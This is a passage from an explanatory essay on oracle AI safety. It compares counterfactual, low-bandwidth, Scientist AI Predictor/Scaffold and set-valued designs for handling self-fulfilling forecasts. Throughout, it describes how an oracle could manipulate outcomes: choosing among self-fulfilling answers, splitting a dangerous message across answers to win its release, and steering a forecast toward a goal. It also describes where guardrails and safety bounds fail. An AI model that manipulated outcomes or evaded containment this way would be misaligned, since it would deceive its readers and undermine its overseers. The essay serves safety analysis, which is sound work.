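When the landlord helps likely survivors, there is again a choice between outcomes, because two oracles with separate draws could settle on either 0.25 or about 0.75. Neither oracle can affect its own score by favouring one outcome, but the training doesn't determine which they reach. These results come from calculations, and Armstrong and O'Rourke ran their experiment with only one oracle.

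An operator who owns every relevant oracle can use a single draw for all of them. Rival companies or governments would have to agree on a shared draw and trust each other not to look at erased answers. A small audience therefore helps here only if there are also few oracles. If ten governments each keep an oracle for their own leader, each oracle has one reader, but its erased answers may describe a world that the other nine oracles have influenced.

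### Limiting the oracle to a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that people consider safe. In the strictest version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". A one-word answer is very unlikely to persuade anyone to release the oracle, and this design doesn't require erasing anything.

But an oracle can choose between self-fulfilling outcomes with a single word. If the landlord asks whether the shop will survive and helps only after a "yes", either answer will probably come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this problem and recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. They warn most strongly against questions where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely. An operator who can do more in response to a forecast has fewer safe questions to ask.

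The oracle must also care only about the reward for its next answer, or it might spread a dangerous message over several answers that are each harmless alone. The same danger arises with several oracles. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. If they ask two oracles for 5 bits each, the combined message might be dangerous. They can avoid this by checking and rewarding the first oracle's half before they run the second, but half an answer is often impossible to check.

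### Training without consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for Scientist AI that doesn't require erasure. People may read every answer, but the consequences of those answers never guide its training.

The design separates predicting from answering. A Predictor estimates probabilities from a fixed set of data, and a program called the Scaffold decides what to release. The data record most text as a claim that somebody made, so a statement from a flat-earth website becomes the fact that the website made it. The Predictor then has to explain why people write what they do, which is meant to keep it from imitating their goals.

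Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that rewards or selects a Predictor for the actual, predicted or desired consequences of releasing its answers. Developers may not even choose between saved versions of the model by how accurate their answers proved after release. A chief executive who tried two oracles on her hospital's wards and kept the one with the better record would break this rule, and might select the manipulative one. Developers can still add later outcomes to the data for a future training run, as ordinary observations.

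The Predictor also learns to answer questions about the effects of its own answers, such as how likely closure would be if the Scaffold released a figure of 0.4. The Scaffold looks for an answer, q, that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate, y is the event, x is the background information, and "do" again marks an action, not an observation. This is the fixed-point condition, f(p) = p, with the Predictor's estimate in place of the true reaction. For the ward, when only the chief executive reads the prediction, the solution is again 0.63.

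The number of readers doesn't appear in this equation, but it affects how well the Predictor can estimate the readers' reaction. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding to the data small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes. These could teach the Predictor that forecasts have effects, but they probably wouldn't teach it the point at which a new head of government would act.

They also give an example in which almost any forecast comes true. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of moving up equals the released forecast if that forecast is from 1/4 to 3/4. A forecaster that wanted the number to reach 5 could forecast 3/4 whenever the number was below 5 and forecast 1/4 whenever it was above 5, and every forecast would be correct.

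The ideal Predictor can't do this, because it treats mirror-image futures alike. If it favours upward moves when the number is −3, it must favour downward moves equally at 3. A forecaster aiming for 5 would favour upward moves at both. However, a Predictor that steered the number towards zero would also satisfy this condition. Bengio and colleagues want training to preserve the symmetry, but admit it is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

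### Who writes the Scaffold's rules?

If several answers satisfy the equation, the Scaffold has to choose between them by explicit, audited criteria. Bengio and colleagues would allow it to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm. In the example of the landlord who helps likely survivors, that answer depends on how harm is defined. If harm means that the shop closes, the Scaffold reports 0.75 and she cuts the rent. If it means that she loses rental income, the Scaffold reports 0.25 and she doesn't. Both rules are explicit, and an auditor could confirm that the Scaffold followed either one.

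If no answer satisfies the equation, the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest, but that choice can decide the outcome. The landlord helps only if the reported chance of closure is above 0.5. The shop's chance of closing is 0.75 without her help and 0.25 with it. A report of 0.5 therefore misses the resulting probability by 0.25, and a report of 0.51 misses it by 0.26. The Scaffold would choose 0.5, so the landlord would not help, although she would have helped if it had released the slightly less accurate report.

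The Scaffold also has a guardrail. Designers name a harmful event, and the Scaffold withholds any answer whose release would raise the predicted odds of that event too much compared with giving no answer. Suppose the harmful events are the ward's closure and the fuel shortage, and the limit is a doubling of the odds.

| Forecast | Chance without an answer | Chance after release | Increase in odds | Released? |
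|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward closure, published | 0.25 | 0.36 | 1.7 times | Yes |
| Ward closure, secret | 0.25 | 0.63 | 5 times | No |
| Fuel shortage, published | 0.25 | 0.83 | 15 times | No |
| Fuel shortage, secret | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.4 times | Yes |

The guardrail limits each answer's predicted effect, however large the audience, which is an advantage over any rule that only limits the number of readers. But it doesn't limit the answers' combined effect. If each answer raised the odds by 10%, twenty answers could raise them almost sevenfold. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate check that the total effect stays acceptable.

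The guardrail also covers only the harms that its designers named. The paper's examples include an excessive concentration of economic, computing or political resources in a single actor, which is the harm people fear most from an oracle with one powerful reader. If that reader also writes the rules, she can leave this harm out. The requirement for audited criteria doesn't specify who should write or audit them. If thousands of people relied on the same answers, some might object to a bad rule, but an operator who is the only reader may be the only person who knows the rule exists.

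### What the safety argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues give an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. It is the product of two quantities:

- the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training losses
- the greatest factor by which training could increase that share

Nobody can calculate either quantity directly. The argument that the bound is small rests on the claim that serious harm requires many coordinated errors, which random variation rarely produces and nothing in training would favour.

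They illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 dangerous messages to each. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the figures only give a sense of scale.

A single powerful reader weakens this argument. Suppose a head of government would launch an attack after reading one particular forecast. One guardrail failure would then be enough to cause the attack, and its probability would be 1 in 100 under the same illustrative figures. Bengio and colleagues limit their claim to harms that require many errors or very large ones. Their argument may therefore not cover an oracle whose audience is restricted to someone who can do enormous damage with one decision.

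They also exclude misuse by people, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and deliberate manipulation of the training data. They leave open whether their guarantees hold when several Predictors interact. So the argument covers hidden goals in the Predictor, but not a rival with a similar system or an operator who uses accurate forecasts to do harm.

### Reporting a range

Heitzig wants to remove the oracle's choice without removing its influence. When several answers would be self-fulfilling, his oracle reports a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance.

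Requiring the resulting probability to fall somewhere in the reported set isn't enough. The range from 0 to 1 always meets that requirement but gives the reader no information. For the startup with self-fulfilling answers at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, reporting any one of those numbers alone would also meet it, so the oracle would still have a choice.

Heitzig's stronger condition allows for readers who narrow the set down and act on only part of it. The set, C, must contain exactly the probabilities that can result:

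C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Here C′ is any subset of C, and f(C′) is the event's probability after readers act on C′. The empty set stands for no answer. More than one set can satisfy this condition, but the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that one of them is contained in all the others, and the oracle reports that one.

To find it, the oracle starts with the probability that would hold if it gave no answer. It then adds the probability that would result if readers acted on that number, and repeats this step until nothing new appears. For the startup, Heitzig sets the starting point at 0.4. If the oracle announced 0.4, discouraged investors would reduce the chance of success to 0.31. Announcing 0.31 would reduce it to 0.23, and the sequence would approach 0.1. It never reaches 0.8 or 0.9, because 0.8 is the unstable answer that separates sequences that rise toward 0.9 from those that fall toward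 0.1.

The exact answer depends on how readers respond to ranges and on which rule the designers choose.

| Rule | Answer for the startup |
|---|---|
| Smallest interval, if a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the numbers in it | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Smallest set, if ambiguity unsettles the founder and pulls the outcome towards 0.4 | 0.10 to about 0.26, with scattered values up to 0.40 |
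| Smallest set that includes every self-fulfilling number, with the same unsettled founder | 0.10 to 0.90 |

The first row applies one of Heitzig's theorems to his example, and the other two come from his own calculation. He regards choosing between the smallest set and the one that includes every self-fulfilling number as a real modelling decision. The choice matters a great deal to the founder, because only the widest answer allows for the possibility that success is likely.

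Under the interval rule, the range depends just as much on the estimated chance without an answer. An estimate of 0.79 would produce a range of 0.10 to 0.79, while 0.81 would produce 0.81 to 0.90. Heitzig acknowledges that outcomes test only the answer the oracle gives, and leaves open how it should learn what would happen after any other answer. An oracle with no choice of answer could therefore still affect the result through estimates that nobody can check.

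### Ranges for an operator with a threshold

Heitzig's proof that a suitable set exists doesn't require continuous reactions, so it covers an operator who acts only above a threshold. No single number would be correct for the landlord who rescues the shop when closure looks likely. The oracle starts at 0.75, the chance of closure if it says nothing, and the calculation then alternates between 0.25 and 0.75, so the answer is that pair.

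For the landlord who helps likely survivors, the smallest set contains only 0.25. The shop will probably close, even though the oracle hasn't chosen this answer. Under the rule that includes every self-fulfilling number, the answer is again the pair 0.25 and 0.75.

Other results do require continuity. One guarantees that the step-by-step calculation reaches the smallest closed set (one that includes its limits) in the ordinary mathematical limit. Another gives the interval from the starting point to a self-fulfilling answer, but it also requires that higher reports never lower the event's probability. Heitzig's guarantee that the calculation works in the limit for averages and other statistics also requires continuity.

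These results matter little for an operator with only two possible responses, because the calculation stops producing new values after a few steps. The difficulty arises when an operator who acts only above a threshold and a public that responds gradually read the same answer. Suppose that without a forecast nobody helps the shop, and its chance of survival is 0.25. Villagers who read a report of p add 0.5p to this chance, and the landlord adds another 0.2 if the report is at least 0.5.

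The calculation then gives 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, approaching 0.5 without reaching it. An oracle that reported a range of 0.25 to 0.5 would be wrong, because a reader could settle on 0.5, and then the landlord would help and the chance would become 0.7. If the calculation continues from there, it approaches 0.9, so the correct range is 0.25 to 0.9. Heitzig also offers a version that rounds ranges outwards, for example to two decimal places, and always finishes in a limited number of steps. Here, rounding carries the calculation past the landlord's threshold, so it finds the correct range.

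A range also leaves more of the decision to the reader. A landlord who reads that the shop's chance of survival is either 0.25 or 0.75 can work out that the result depends on her and decide whether to save the shop. A large audience can't easily do this together. Heitzig's condition covers readers who all act on the same part of the set, but if half of the startup's investors act on 0.1 and the other half on 0.9, the startup's chance of success may match neither number. The full interval from 0.1 to 0.9 would probably still contain it.
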